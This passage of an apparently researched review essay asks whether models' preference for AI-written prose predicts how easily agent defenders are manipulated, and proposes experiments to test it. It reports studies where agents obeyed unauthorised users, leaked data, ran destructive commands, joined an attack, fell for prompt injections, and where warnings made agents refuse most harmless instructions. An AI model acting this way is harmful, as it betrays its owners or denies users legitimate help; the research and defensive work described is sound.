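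The strongest models lost the most to this hazard, about 55% of their earlier successes. The weaker group lost less to it, since even that group's most damaging hazard, a tool failing without reporting whether it had done its work, eliminated only 34%. The pattern was reversed in the persuasion experiments, where weaker models were generally easier to persuade, and in TrustFork, where cheaper models did more harm. Perhaps a capable agent is more likely to find the message, understand it and carry out the request. General capability doesn't predict vulnerability in the same direction on every test, so a bias score that merely tracked capability would sometimes rank defenders in the wrong order.

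Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, observed unauthorised requests in a less controlled setting. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to agents that ran around the clock and had their own email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner. The researchers tried to make the agents fail, using impersonation, social pressure and other methods.

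Agents obeyed non-owners who had no right to instruct them, disclosed sensitive information and in some cases carried out destructive commands. One agent disabled its email program in a dispute over keeping material confidential, without properly checking that the material was gone. The researchers issued most of the instructions themselves, so these cases again show agents deferring to people. In one case, someone posed as an agent's owner, which shows how an attacker can exploit weak identity checks.

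Shapira and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and report eleven cases of failure, with no rates. The design is sensible for finding out whether a vulnerability exists, because one clear example is enough. It can't show how often agents obey non-owners or whether Kimi obeys them more often than Claude. The study also didn't compare how agents respond to the same request from a human and from an AI.

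In this experiment, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, as anyone worried about AI-AI bias would expect. But in one of the cases where attacks failed, agents coordinated with each other over suspicious requests. A defender that ignored all its peers would avoid attacks passed on by them, but it would also miss their warnings.

Agents outside the laboratory have also followed one another into serious misconduct. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists a general inclination to help "peers" among the reasons that OpenAI's agents joined in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. However, those agents shared a goal and were not defending anyone against the others.

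## What safety training, adversarial framing and warnings do to deference

Developers train models to refuse to help with crimes and to ignore commands planted in web pages. Preferring model-written prose breaks neither rule, so the preference could survive safety training unchanged. It could still stop affecting how an agent responds to harmful requests, because an agent that recognises a request as harmful has a reason to refuse it however it is written.

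A simple model helps to show when each of these would be true. Suppose that an agent recognises a share $q$ of hostile messages as harmful and refuses them all, and that it obeys the others at a rate $c$. Its attack success rate is then

$$V = (1 - q)\,c$$

Suppose also that $c$ is 40% for human-written messages and 60% for model-written ones. (All these numbers are invented.) If the agent recognises 10% of attacks, model-written prose raises the success rate from 36% to 54%. If it recognises 99%, the rate rises from 0.4% to 0.6%. The same preference adds 18 percentage points in the first case and only 0.2 in the second.

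This assumes that prose has no effect on recognition, which may be wrong. If polished requests looked more legitimate and the second agent recognised only 97% of the model-written attacks, those attacks would succeed 1.8% of the time, four and a half times as often as the human-written ones. Training, framing and warnings could change either $q$ or $c$, and few experiments separate the two.

### Base models and trained models

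A base model has had only the initial language training. Post-training, which includes safety training, usually adds instruction tuning, which uses examples of instructions with good answers, and preference tuning, which steers the model towards the answers that judges prefer. Researchers could measure the effect of post-training on AI-AI bias by showing the base and post-trained versions of a model the same pairs of human-written and model-written texts. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, so the evidence here comes from studies of other biases.

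The broadest comparison concerns human groups. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", then used a classifier to label the results as positive, neutral or negative. Among the 56 models that could continue such a sentence directly, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher for "they" than for "we". In human-written web text, the corresponding figures were 68% and 70%.

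Instruction-tuned models were less hostile to "them" than their base versions, but favoured "us" about as much. Preference-tuned models showed less of both biases, but they received a different prompt, which can affect the results. Of the few models that could handle both prompts, one showed more of both biases with the second prompt and another showed less of both.

Hu and colleagues have stronger evidence that the content of the training data matters. When they trained models further on tweets by American partisans, the "we" figure rose from 86% to 361% and the "they" figure from 83% to 550%. Removing the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the tweets kept a small model's biases at about their original level or lower. The study didn't measure AI-AI bias or vulnerability.

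*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared self-preference in base and post-trained models. Each model chose between its own answer and another. Its score was how often it chose its own answer minus how often a panel of three stronger models chose that answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6 points as a base model and 0.2 after post-training.

That may not be a cure, because a bad judge can get a high score without favouring itself. Suppose the panel prefers a weak model's answer 25% of the time. If the model chooses at random, it picks its own answer half the time and scores 25 points. Guessing could also explain why the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 while the 14-billion version scored 2.1.

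Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, guarded against this problem by first testing judges on pairs of very unequal answers and keeping only the judges that were right at least 80% of the time. They then measured self-preference on pairs of nearly equal quality. Among the 20 models they studied, the more capable ones often had more self-preference. Post-training may therefore have lowered Llama's score by making it a better judge rather than a less partial one.

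Neither study provides much evidence about AI-AI bias, because both compared models' answers only with other models' answers. If the judge and the panel all liked model-written prose equally, subtracting the panel's rate would remove that shared preference. Yang and colleagues deliberately subtract general style preferences. A model could therefore have almost no self-preference and still have a large AI-AI bias.

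Chen, Wang and colleagues found that when another model rewrote both answers in the same "attractive" style, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points in base Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 in the 70B version. The rewriting changed the meaning very little, so surface style probably caused much of the original preference.

Post-training could also widen the gap between models and people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was small, but the gap between base and instruction-tuned models grew over successive generations of Qwen. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that the answers people prefer from an AI may differ from those they would give themselves, which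 may be one reason for the gap. They found that training on human preferences can make a model's responses less human-like even when humans wrote all the training responses.

A model that behaves less like people might have more AI-AI bias, but not necessarily, since it could become less human in ways unrelated to prose. Post-training also changes how models write; *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that post-trained models share less exact wording with human text than base models do when both continue the same passages. Researchers would therefore have to vary the writer's and the reader's training separately, or they could mistake a change in the prose for a change in the reader's preference.

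A preference that a model acquires before post-training might also survive it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied what models read about AI during their initial training, then gave them all the same post-training, which included 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them safety examples. The models that had read positive material about AI remained better aligned than the baseline. This suggests that post-training doesn't erase everything that came before, but it is only an analogy, because a preference for a style of prose is a different kind of trait.

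### Ranking sources and resisting arguments

Safety training can also teach a model to rank its sources. Chu attributes every surveyed attack that comes through an agent's tools to a reversal of that ranking, called "principal trust inversion". To train against this, developers can give the model examples in which a web page or tool result contradicts the user, and reward it for following the user. They also need examples in which the web page or tool result is useful, or the model may learn to ignore web pages altogether.

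This training should make an agent's obedience depend less on how well a text is written, because a source's rank depends on where the text came from. An agent that has learned the rule perfectly would reject a command on a web page even if the command were harmless and beautifully written. But the rule covers only instructions, and a web page can also influence an agent with false claims. If a page lists new bank details for a supplier, the agent still has to decide whether to believe them. The rule also gives less protection when the attacker works through a peer agent that has real authority over the task.

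Software can enforce the same ranking while an agent runs. In *What Guides the Agent?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each part of the input influences the output. When the model decides to use a tool, the monitor finds the passage that led to the decision and checks whether its source has enough authority for that action. Good prose can't raise a passage's authority, although it might still affect which passage guides the model.

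In tests on ten agent configurations, the monitor caught 93.4% of unauthorised actions and raised false alarms on 6.7% of legitimate ones. If one action in a thousand were unauthorised, these rates would produce about 72 false alarms for every attack caught. The monitor also needs access to the model's internal workings, which many operators don't have. Gao and colleagues measured how well the monitor detected attacks, which is relevant to vulnerability but not to AI-AI bias.

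A model trained to resist persuasion can succeed by never changing its mind. If developers train it only on misleading arguments, they reward it for keeping right answers and never for correcting wrong ones. If an agent is right 80% of the time on its own and its adviser is right 95% of the time, ignoring the adviser makes the agent 15 points less accurate than following it would. A claim that training has made a model harder to persuade therefore means little without a test of how often the model still accepts good advice.

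A model that is better at resisting false arguments may not be better at resisting harmful requests, since Basta and colleagues found no link between the two in their customer-service tests. A developer who trained a model to resist one would still have to test it on the other.

### A market with dishonest sellers

Adversarial framing means telling an agent that the other party may be trying to manipulate it. An agent's beliefs about the other party can change how it treats that party. For example, agents dividing up points stopped treating humans fairly once they doubted that they were dealing with humans.

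In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents bought meals or building work for customers and others sold them for businesses. Each buyer had to find a business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price, and could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The researchers also added dishonest sellers.

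In the manipulation test, some businesses' descriptions contained fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or prompt injections of two strengths. Bansal and colleagues compared these with honest descriptions and recorded the average number of payments, out of three, that went to the manipulative business.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to every tactic. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted well, usually making fewer than one payment on average to the manipulative seller, although Gemini's average rose to 1.6 under the stronger prompt injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and often sent that seller all their payments under prompt injection. Fake credentials and invented reviews worked particularly well on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

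Qwen3-14B needs separate treatment because it rarely completed a payment to any seller, honest or manipulative. A test that counted only successful attacks would make it look safe.

The researchers varied what sellers wrote but kept what they told buyers about sellers the same. The results therefore show which models resisted manipulation without a specific warning, but can't show how much a warning would have helped GPT-4o. They also don't measure AI-AI bias, because a language model generated all the businesses' names and descriptions, leaving no human-written ones for comparison.

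In the same market, all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias, and in some conditions they always took the first offer. Yet GPT-4o was easy to manipulate and Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, so this bias would not have shown which of the two was vulnerable.

Bias toward a position in the search results, by contrast, did coincide with vulnerability. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about equally among three identical businesses, regardless of their order in the list. Qwen3-4B, one of the most vulnerable models, picked the third business 57.1% of the time in the restaurant market and 66.7% in the other market, though the small model's general weakness may explain both its bias and its vulnerability. Because the results differ between choice biases, each bias needs to be tested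 separately as a predictor of vulnerability.

### Changing how far an agent trusts a peer

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, changed an agent's trust in another agent directly. One agent held sensitive information and the other asked for help with a task. In a typical scenario, a project manager needed the total cost of a team's salaries. The total was enough for the task, so adding names and individual salaries counted as over-exposure. The researchers set trust to low, default or high and ran 1,488 conversations over 19 scenarios, using several models and software frameworks. These are the over-exposure rates in one framework:

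| Model | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Llama disclosed the least at the default setting and the most at high trust. As with the legal judges, a single bias score couldn't match both rankings. An operator using such a score to choose a defender would first need to know how the agent's instructions described its peers.

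The size of the increase is harder to interpret. Besides describing the other agent, the trust setting controlled how strictly the agent refused or checked requests and how much detail it added. Some of the extra disclosure was therefore built into the design, although the differences between models were not.

Xu, Qi and colleagues also claim that higher trust made agents more successful at their tasks. This is plausible, but the success rates they quote for Llama don't support it, because they are identical to Llama's over-exposure rates and the figure they cite plots over-exposure.

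Over-exposure was also higher for urgent requests and those outside the agent's usual task (41%) than for attacks involving impersonation (20%). Changing the trust setting made less difference to the impersonation attacks. The researchers think clear signs of hostility made these attacks easier to detect. The formula at the start of this section predicts this pattern, since anything that makes an agent more obliging has less effect once the agent recognises most of the attacks. But the requests differed in other ways too, and nobody varied who wrote them, so this only indirectly supports the idea that style stops mattering once an agent recognises harm.

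### Warnings and their cost

An operator can tell an agent to distrust suspicious messages. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, tested this on seven agents running a simulated chemistry laboratory. After the agents began work, one received a malicious instruction designed to make the team destroy its equipment. The researchers counted a run as robust if the destructive action never happened.

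The study compared four defences. Passive instructions told every agent to beware of suspicious messages, and active instructions also told it to stop them from spreading. The other two defences, called vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of handling a different malicious request safely. In the passive version the agent remembered refusing, and in the active version it also remembered warning its peers. A separate experiment measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless instructions. The table shows averages for five OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier.

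| Defence | Robust runs | Harmless instructions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Both kinds of instruction roughly halved the number of successful attacks, but they also made agents reject many harmless requests. The problem was clearest in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Active instructions raised its robustness from 80.6% to 100% but cut its acceptance of harmless instructions from 91.7% to 16.7%, which would make it useless in many jobs.

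The vaccines gave similar protection with no measurable downside. An example of a hostile message may help an agent recognise others, whereas a general warning may just make it refuse more often. The vaccines did not work equally well on every model, though. The passive version made the August 2024 release of GPT-4o perfectly robust but did not help GPT-4o mini, which remained at 50%.

Warnings also changed which models looked safest. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo had the highest robustness without a defence, at 86.1% each. With active instructions, GPT-4 Turbo reached 100% and GPT-3.5 fell to 66.7%, the lowest of the five. Each figure comes from only 36 runs, so chance could account for some of GPT-3.5's fall. Still, a score that predicted vulnerability without a warning might no longer do so once the operator added one.

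The experiment counted a run as robust if no damage occurred, even if the run ended because the agents stopped exchanging messages or reached a message limit. A robust result therefore doesn't always mean that the team dealt with the attack and carried on. The harmless instructions were only a rough substitute for real teamwork. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple attacks and one scenario, so the exact size of the trade-off may differ in newer systems.

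They measured vulnerability and cooperation, but not AI-AI bias. The peers were all AI agents, and the instructions were about suspicious messages in general, so we can't tell whether the warnings reduced trust in AI specifically or made the agents wary of everyone. The résumé experiment showed that a prompt can change bias too, but nobody seems to have tested whether one instruction lowers both bias and vulnerability in the same models.

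Other defences assess each peer message without asking the agent to distrust everyone. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) describes one that scores messages between agents for trustworthiness. On a set of physics questions, it cut the success rate of one attack on GPT-4o agents from 89.7% to 15.9%. In further tests with three of four agents compromised, the success rate stayed below 25%. Results like these depend on the attack and the system, and in TrustFork a forced check before acting barely reduced harm. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) still lists coordinating agents securely without losing efficiency as an open problem.

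An effective defence may also leave less for a bias score to predict. Xu, Qi and colleagues tested two defences, splitting secrets between several agents and adding a guardian agent to coach and supervise the one holding the information. Without either defence, at high trust, Llama disclosed too much in 71% of conversations and DeepSeek in 50%. Splitting the secrets cut these rates to 38% and 39%, and the guardian cut them to 36% and 40%. The gap between the two models therefore shrank from 21 percentage points to 1 with splitting and 4 with the guardian. If other defences have the same effect, even a perfect measure of a model's natural deference would be little help in predicting which protected agent is safer.

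## How the prediction could be tested

Testing claim (b), that models with more AI-AI bias are more vulnerable, requires bias and vulnerability scores for the same models. Nobody seems to have published both scores for more than two models. Researchers have run similar tests on other biases and found correlations ranging from slightly below zero to 0.91. The reasons for that spread help in designing a test for AI-AI bias.

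### Other biases as predictors of behaviour

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that related words have similar lists. Embeddings reflect stereotypes in the text used to build them. For example, male words may be closer to career words, and female words to family words. Researchers often measure this with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), and many assumed that lowering an embedding's score would make programs built on it fairer.

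In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias measured in embeddings predicts bias in the programs that use them. They raised and lowered the bias of embeddings, trained programs on each version and measured how unevenly the programs treated different groups. One program identified whom a pronoun referred to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. Bias in the embeddings correlated moderately with bias in the programs in a few conditions, but in most the correlation was absent or negative.

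Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected a mismatch. One version of WEAT had asked whether male words were closer to maths than to the arts, while the pronoun test was about occupations. They generated 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias and took the words for WEAT from the programs' own test material. These are the correlations for gender bias:

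| Words used in WEAT | Pronoun program | Hate-speech program |
|---|---|---|
| Original lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Words from the program's own test | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

Matching the words turned a useless predictor of pronoun errors into a very good one. But Katô and Miyao also used the matching words to raise and lower the bias, so these embeddings differed widely in the stereotype that the pronoun test measured. Unaltered embeddings might differ too little to produce such a high correlation.

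Matching did not help much with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word alone doesn't make a tweet hateful, so the program's decision depends on more than the associations of single words. A defender agent's decision about a request also depends on much more than how the request is written. The pronoun program still performed unevenly when its embedding had a WEAT score of zero, so a low score did not guarantee fairness either.

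Psychologists have had a similar argument about whether measured bias predicts how people behave. The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly people sort words when, for example, the same key stands for a racial group and for unpleasant words. In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) combined studies that compared IAT scores with discriminatory behaviour. They found that the IAT predicted this behaviour poorly, and no better than asking people about their attitudes. For tests about Black and White people, the average correlation was 0.148. An earlier analysis led by Anthony Greenwald, who helped create the test, had put it at 0.236.

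Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, traced most of the difference to which correlations each analysis included. The 100 correlations that appeared identically in both analyses averaged 0.259. Another 52, which only Oswald and colleagues included, averaged 0.025, and there was no theoretical reason to expect a link in those cases. So matching the test to the outcome mattered here too. But leaving out such cases also makes a test look more useful than it would be to someone who doesn't know in advance what it predicts.

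Greenwald and his co-authors argue that even small correlations matter, because a slight bias can affect many people at once or the same person many times. In their reply, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald's team maintain that all the analyses show the IAT to be a poor predictor of discrimination. A later estimate, quoted by the blog Replication Index, was only 0.097. (Both sides disclosed outside interests. Greenwald and Nosek were officers of a non-profit that develops such tests, and three of the critics were consultants for a company offering services on legal uses of social science.)

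Both sides could be right, because a bias can do a lot of harm in total without showing who will do it. If two scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the chance that the person with the higher score on one also has the higher score on the other is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This gives 55% for a correlation of 0.148 and 58% for 0.236. A buyer who used such a test to choose between two defender agents would do little better than chance.

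In the closest precedent, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models to pair words with social groups, and then to make decisions such as which of two people should lead a workshop on weddings and which on management. They tested the link between the associations and the decisions in GPT-4. A one-unit increase in association bias, on a scale from −1 to 1, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. That would raise an even chance to about 73%.

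Bai and colleagues compared prompts given to one model, so this is not the kind of prediction that claim (b) makes. GPT-4 also did both tasks in the same prompt, so it could follow its own word pairings when it made the decision. Across the eight models, larger ones tended to have more association bias, but decision bias seemed unrelated to size, so ranking models by association bias would not necessarily give the same order as ranking them by decision bias. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their decision task mirrors the association task, and they expect a bias test to predict better when it resembles the decisions that matter.

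They also found that GPT-4 was less biased when it had to say yes or no about one person than when it had to assign two people to two roles. A defender usually accepts or refuses a single request, so if the same pattern holds, the shopping test would overstate how much prose affects the defender.

The strongest links in these studies appeared when the bias test closely resembled the behaviour, and when researchers compared altered versions of one system or repeated answers from one model. A test of claim (b) using product descriptions has neither advantage. The link can be weak even when the test resembles the behaviour. In TrustFork, acting on a risky adviser's advice despite contrary evidence had a correlation of only about 0.14 with harm in the same runs.

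### Measuring the bias

A test could start with the forced choice that Laurito and colleagues used, showing each pair of texts in both orders. Researchers should separately report the pairs that a model decides by position, because they can hide a preference. Laurito and colleagues used one selection prompt for each task and treated very high rates of unclear answers as a reason to adjust it. To rank models, researchers need several prompts, which they should finalize before seeing any results, because in the résumé experiment one added instruction changed which model looked least biased.

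Researchers should test each model twice, with different items. The correlation between the two sets of scores estimates the test's reliability. Averaging scores over many prompts also helps. When Bai and colleagues compared two measures of association bias, the correlation was 0.36 for single prompts and 0.72 after they averaged scores across the prompts for each stereotype.

The embedding results are a reason to add a second bias test that is closer to a defender's work. The models could read two harmless messages to a help desk, one written by a person and one by a model, and choose the one that makes the better case. If this test predicted vulnerability and the product test did not, the idea behind claim (b) could still be right, but the existing scores would not help in choosing a defender.

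Human judges would make the same choices, so that the researchers can tell whether the models' preference counts as a bias at all.

### Sending matched requests

In the second part, the same models would act as defender agents in a simulated office with invented customers. Each agent would receive requests that vary in four ways:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Author | Human or AI |
| Label | None, human or AI |
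| Harm | Benign or harmful |
| Warning | Absent or present |

Testing every combination gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 conditions. This factorial design lets researchers see how the factors interact, for example whether a warning removes the advantage of AI-written prose or just makes the agent refuse more of everything.

The human-written and AI-written requests have to match in content. A person and a model could each write from the same fact sheet, listing who is asking, what they want and what reasons they give, with the same word limit. Checkers who don't know who wrote which text would then reject any pair in which one version contains an extra reason. The human writers should include people who write persuasively for a living, because otherwise the test might only show that models write better than amateurs. The AI writers should come from outside the model families under test, so that self-preference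 can't affect the result.

Researchers could vary whether a request is harmful without changing its wording. Suppose a caller asks to put a new email address on an account. The request is benign if the account record shows that the caller passed an identity check, and harmful if it shows that the caller failed. If only the record differs, the wording can't explain a difference in results between the two conditions.

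The label would appear as a sender description and would be assigned at random, so it would often be false. The warning would be a sentence in the operator's instructions saying that some callers may be dishonest. It should not mention AI, because that would also change the meaning of the label. Each request would start a new conversation, and the researchers would record whether the agent carried out the action. The refusal rates for harmful and benign requests both matter, because refusing a harmful request protects the user, while refusing a benign one denies them legitimate help.

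With 200 requests in each condition, each model would receive 4,800 requests, and 30 models would receive 144,000 in total. That is fewer than the 250,000 attack attempts in CAISI's competition.

### What to calculate for each claim

Let $V_m^A$ and $V_m^H$ be the rates at which model *m* carries out harmful requests written by an AI and by a human. Claim (a), that AI-written attacks work better on average, holds if the mean difference across *M* models is above zero:

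$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(V_m^A - V_m^H\right) > 0$$

For claim (b), the quantity is the correlation between the bias $B_m$ and the rate $V_m^A$. Since capability might affect both, the researchers should also calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely bias and vulnerability go together among models of equal capability. With *K* for capability, it is

$$r_{BV \cdot K} = \frac{r_{BV} - r_{BK}\,r_{VK}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{BK}^2)(1 - r_{VK}^2)}}$$

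Suppose that bias and vulnerability have a correlation of 0.5, but more capable models are less biased ($r_{BK} = -0.6$) and less vulnerable ($r_{VK} = -0.7$). The partial correlation between bias and vulnerability, controlling for capability, is then (0.5 − 0.42) / 0.57, or about 0.14. A buyer who already knew each model's capability would learn almost nothing more about its vulnerability from its bias score.

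Claim (c), that one mechanism causes both the bias and the vulnerability, needs a measure of how much AI authorship matters to each model. The AI-author advantage can be expressed in log-odds:

$$D_m = \ln\frac{V_m^A}{1 - V_m^A} - \ln\frac{V_m^H}{1 - V_m^H}$$

The same calculation works for benign requests, and comparing the two tests the third premise, that the preference holds even when complying harms the user. Here are two more invented models:

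| Invented model | Benign, human-written | Benign, AI-written | Harmful, human-written | Harmful, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70% | 80% | 10% | 16% |
| E | 70% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

AI authorship multiplies model D's odds of compliance by 1.71, a log-odds advantage of 0.54, whether the request is benign or harmful. The advantage in percentage points falls from 10 on benign requests to 6 on harmful ones because model D is much less willing to comply with harmful requests. In model E, the advantage disappears when the request is harmful. Premise three holds for D but not for E, and an experiment with only benign requests could not distinguish the two models.

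Reliably distinguishing 16% from 10% takes about 490 requests by each writer. The design provides 1,200 harmful requests by each writer for every model if the researchers average over labels and warnings. They should also report results with and without a warning separately, since an average could hide an advantage that exists only in unwarned agents.

### How many models the test needs

More requests give a better estimate for each model, but they can't make up for having too few models. In a study of claim (b), each model is one data point. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation with a 5% two-sided test, meaning one that would give a false alarm in either direction 5% of the time if there were no correlation. The approximate number of models needed is

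$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For *r* = 0.5, the lower part of the fraction is 0.549. Dividing 2.80 by that gives 5.1, whose square is 26, and adding 3 makes 29. The last column of the table uses the earlier arcsine formula to show what a buyer would gain from each correlation.

| True correlation | Models needed | Chance that the less biased of two models is also the less vulnerable |
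|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 14 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 60% |
| 0.15 | about 350 | 55% |

Solving the formula for *r* gives the smallest correlation that each existing study had enough models to detect by this standard. It is about 0.96 for the five models in the original product test, 0.71 for the 13 in CAISI's competition, and 0.62 for the 18 that Lupinacci and colleagues tested with malicious software. Combining old bias scores with old security scores is therefore unlikely to settle the question, even if somebody found a dozen models that had both.

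Controlling for capability adds only about one model to these numbers, but noise in the tests adds far more. If the bias test had a reliability of 0.5 and the security test 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.27, and detecting it would take just over 100 models instead of 29. Making both tests more reliable would usually be easier than finding another 70 models.

### Related models and rates near zero

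The formula assumes that the models are independent, but models from the same developer often share training data and safety training. If one developer's methods produced low bias and strong resistance for unrelated reasons, three of its models would look like three confirmations of claim (b) when they all reflected the same coincidence. In TrustFork, for example, Mao and colleagues built their 16 systems from only eight models in four families.

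A rough correction gives the number of independent models that a sample is worth. If *n* models come in families of *k*, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\,s_B\,s_V}$$

where $s_B$ and $s_V$ measure how similar family members are in bias and vulnerability, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. Take 30 models in ten families of three, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.7. They are worth only about 14 independent models, enough to detect a correlation of 0.7 but not 0.5. Adding a new family therefore helps more than adding another version of a model that is already in the sample. There may not be 29 unrelated families that are good enough to work as defender agents, let alone 85.

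Another problem is the floor effect, which makes models that almost never comply with harmful requests hard to tell apart. Suppose one model complies once in 1,000 attempts and another once in 100. In a test of 200 harmful requests, the first would have an 82% chance of never complying, and the second a 13% chance. If neither complied, they would look equally safe despite a tenfold difference in their true rates. A model that never complies in 200 attempts could still have a true rate as high as about 1.5%, which could be serious for an agent that handles thousands of requests a day.

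A test that every model fails, like the peer requests in the study by Lupinacci and colleagues, can't rank them either.

The harmful requests should therefore range from minor breaches, such as confirming the time of someone's appointment, to serious ones, such as transferring money. Most models would then fail at some level but not at every level. Every model would have to receive the same range, because making the attacks stronger only for the most resistant models would make the results hard to compare. If some models still never failed, the researchers could say that those models were safer than the rest but could not rank them against one another.

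### Changing the bias to test the cause

Even a strong correlation across independent models could be caused by an unmeasured factor. Researchers could test claim (c) by changing the bias directly through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples.

The researchers would start with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain, and make three versions of it. All three would train on the same pairs of human-written and AI-written product descriptions. The first would learn to choose the AI-written description, and the second the human-written one. The third, a control, would learn from answers picked at random. None of the training would involve requests or security. They would then send the matched requests to all three versions.

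Claim (c) predicts that the AI-author advantage on harmful requests, $D$, will be larger in the version with more bias. For instance, the first version might behave like invented model D and the second like model E. A higher compliance rate on AI-written requests alone would not be enough evidence, because any fine-tuning might weaken a model's refusals. If compliance rose from 10% to 20% for human-written requests and from 16% to 30% for AI-written ones, the model would be more dangerous, but the AI-author advantage would still be 0.54 in log-odds. The control version would show how much of this weakening came from the training itself.

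Before sending any requests, the researchers should check that the training changed more than the answers to shopping questions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues faced a similar problem when choosing methods to remove bias from embeddings. They expected methods that leave each word with the same neighbours to change the WEAT score but little else, so they chose methods that moved the words relative to one another. The researchers could make a comparable check by measuring AI-AI bias on abstracts and film summaries that were not part of the training. If the bias had changed only for products, finding no effect on security would provide little evidence about claim (c).

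The precedents suggest that such an experiment could easily find no effect. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues deliberately changed the bias of embeddings, but couldn't change the programs' behaviour in a reliable direction. Something similar seems to happen with people. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants and found that procedures could change scores on tests such as the IAT, although the effects were often weak. The changes in scores did not explain changes in behaviour, which were generally trivial. But most of the studies used a single short session, and according to the University of Arkansas, in *Research Examines the Link Between Unconscious Bias and Behavior*, only a small percentage examined behaviour or change over time. Fine-tuning can alter a model much more than one session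 alters a person, so the experiment would be a stronger test.

This approach also needs fewer models, because it compares each altered version with another version of the same model. If the average change in the AI-author advantage were as large as its standard deviation across families, about ten families would give the same 80% chance of detecting it. Each family should have several versions trained from different random starting points, since a single fine-tuned model might be unusual. The main weakness is that researchers can freely fine-tune open-weight models but not most of the closed models that companies use as defenders, and the result might not carry over to those closed models.

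### Results that would confirm or refute it

The researchers should publish their criteria before they collect any data. The table shows how they might interpret the main possibilities.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Bias predicts vulnerability among models of equal capability, including in new families | Claim (b) is supported |
| The correlation disappears after controlling for capability | The bias score adds nothing useful to capability scores |
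| Bias predicts the AI-author advantage but not overall vulnerability | The preference extends to requests, but it doesn't show which defender is safer |
| AI-written attacks work better, but equally so in models with high and low bias | Claim (a) is supported, but not (b) |
| Raising the bias raises the AI-author advantage on harmful requests, and lowering it does the opposite | Claim (c) is supported |

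To check that the first result does not depend on one or two models, researchers could leave out each model family in turn and recalculate the correlation. In TrustFork, this would have shown how much the correlation of 0.92 depended on the weakest systems. Researchers should also check whether the prediction holds with the warning present, because an operator who expects attacks will probably include one.

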